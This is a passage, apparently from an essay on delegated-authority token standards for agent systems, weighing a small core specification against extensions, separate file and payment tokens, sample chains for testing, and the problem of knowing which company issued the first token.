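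Such a core is easier to agree on, but companies may depend on the extensions. Ana's folder limit already needs an extension under Niyikiza's draft, and a data vendor that hasn't implemented it would have to refuse even a payment. Ana's software can avoid this by requesting separate tokens for files and payments. The vendor then receives only the payment chain and learns nothing about the company's folders. Separate tokens won't help when two companies need the same special constraint but have each defined their own version.

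The small core is still the better choice for now, because services could adopt it without first agreeing on a vocabulary for everything they do. It would need to be more precise than the present drafts. For example, a limit on an amount should include its currency and unit. The specification should also come with public sample chains and the correct answer for each, so that programmers can check before deployment whether their software handles endpoints, missing fields and hop limits correctly.

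Neither approach establishes whom the vendor is dealing with. Reece separates obtaining an unknown organisation's key, which software can do, from establishing that the key belongs to that organisation. The second always depends on some initial trust. A vendor could therefore verify every hop from Planner to Researcher correctly and still be wrong about which company issued the first token.
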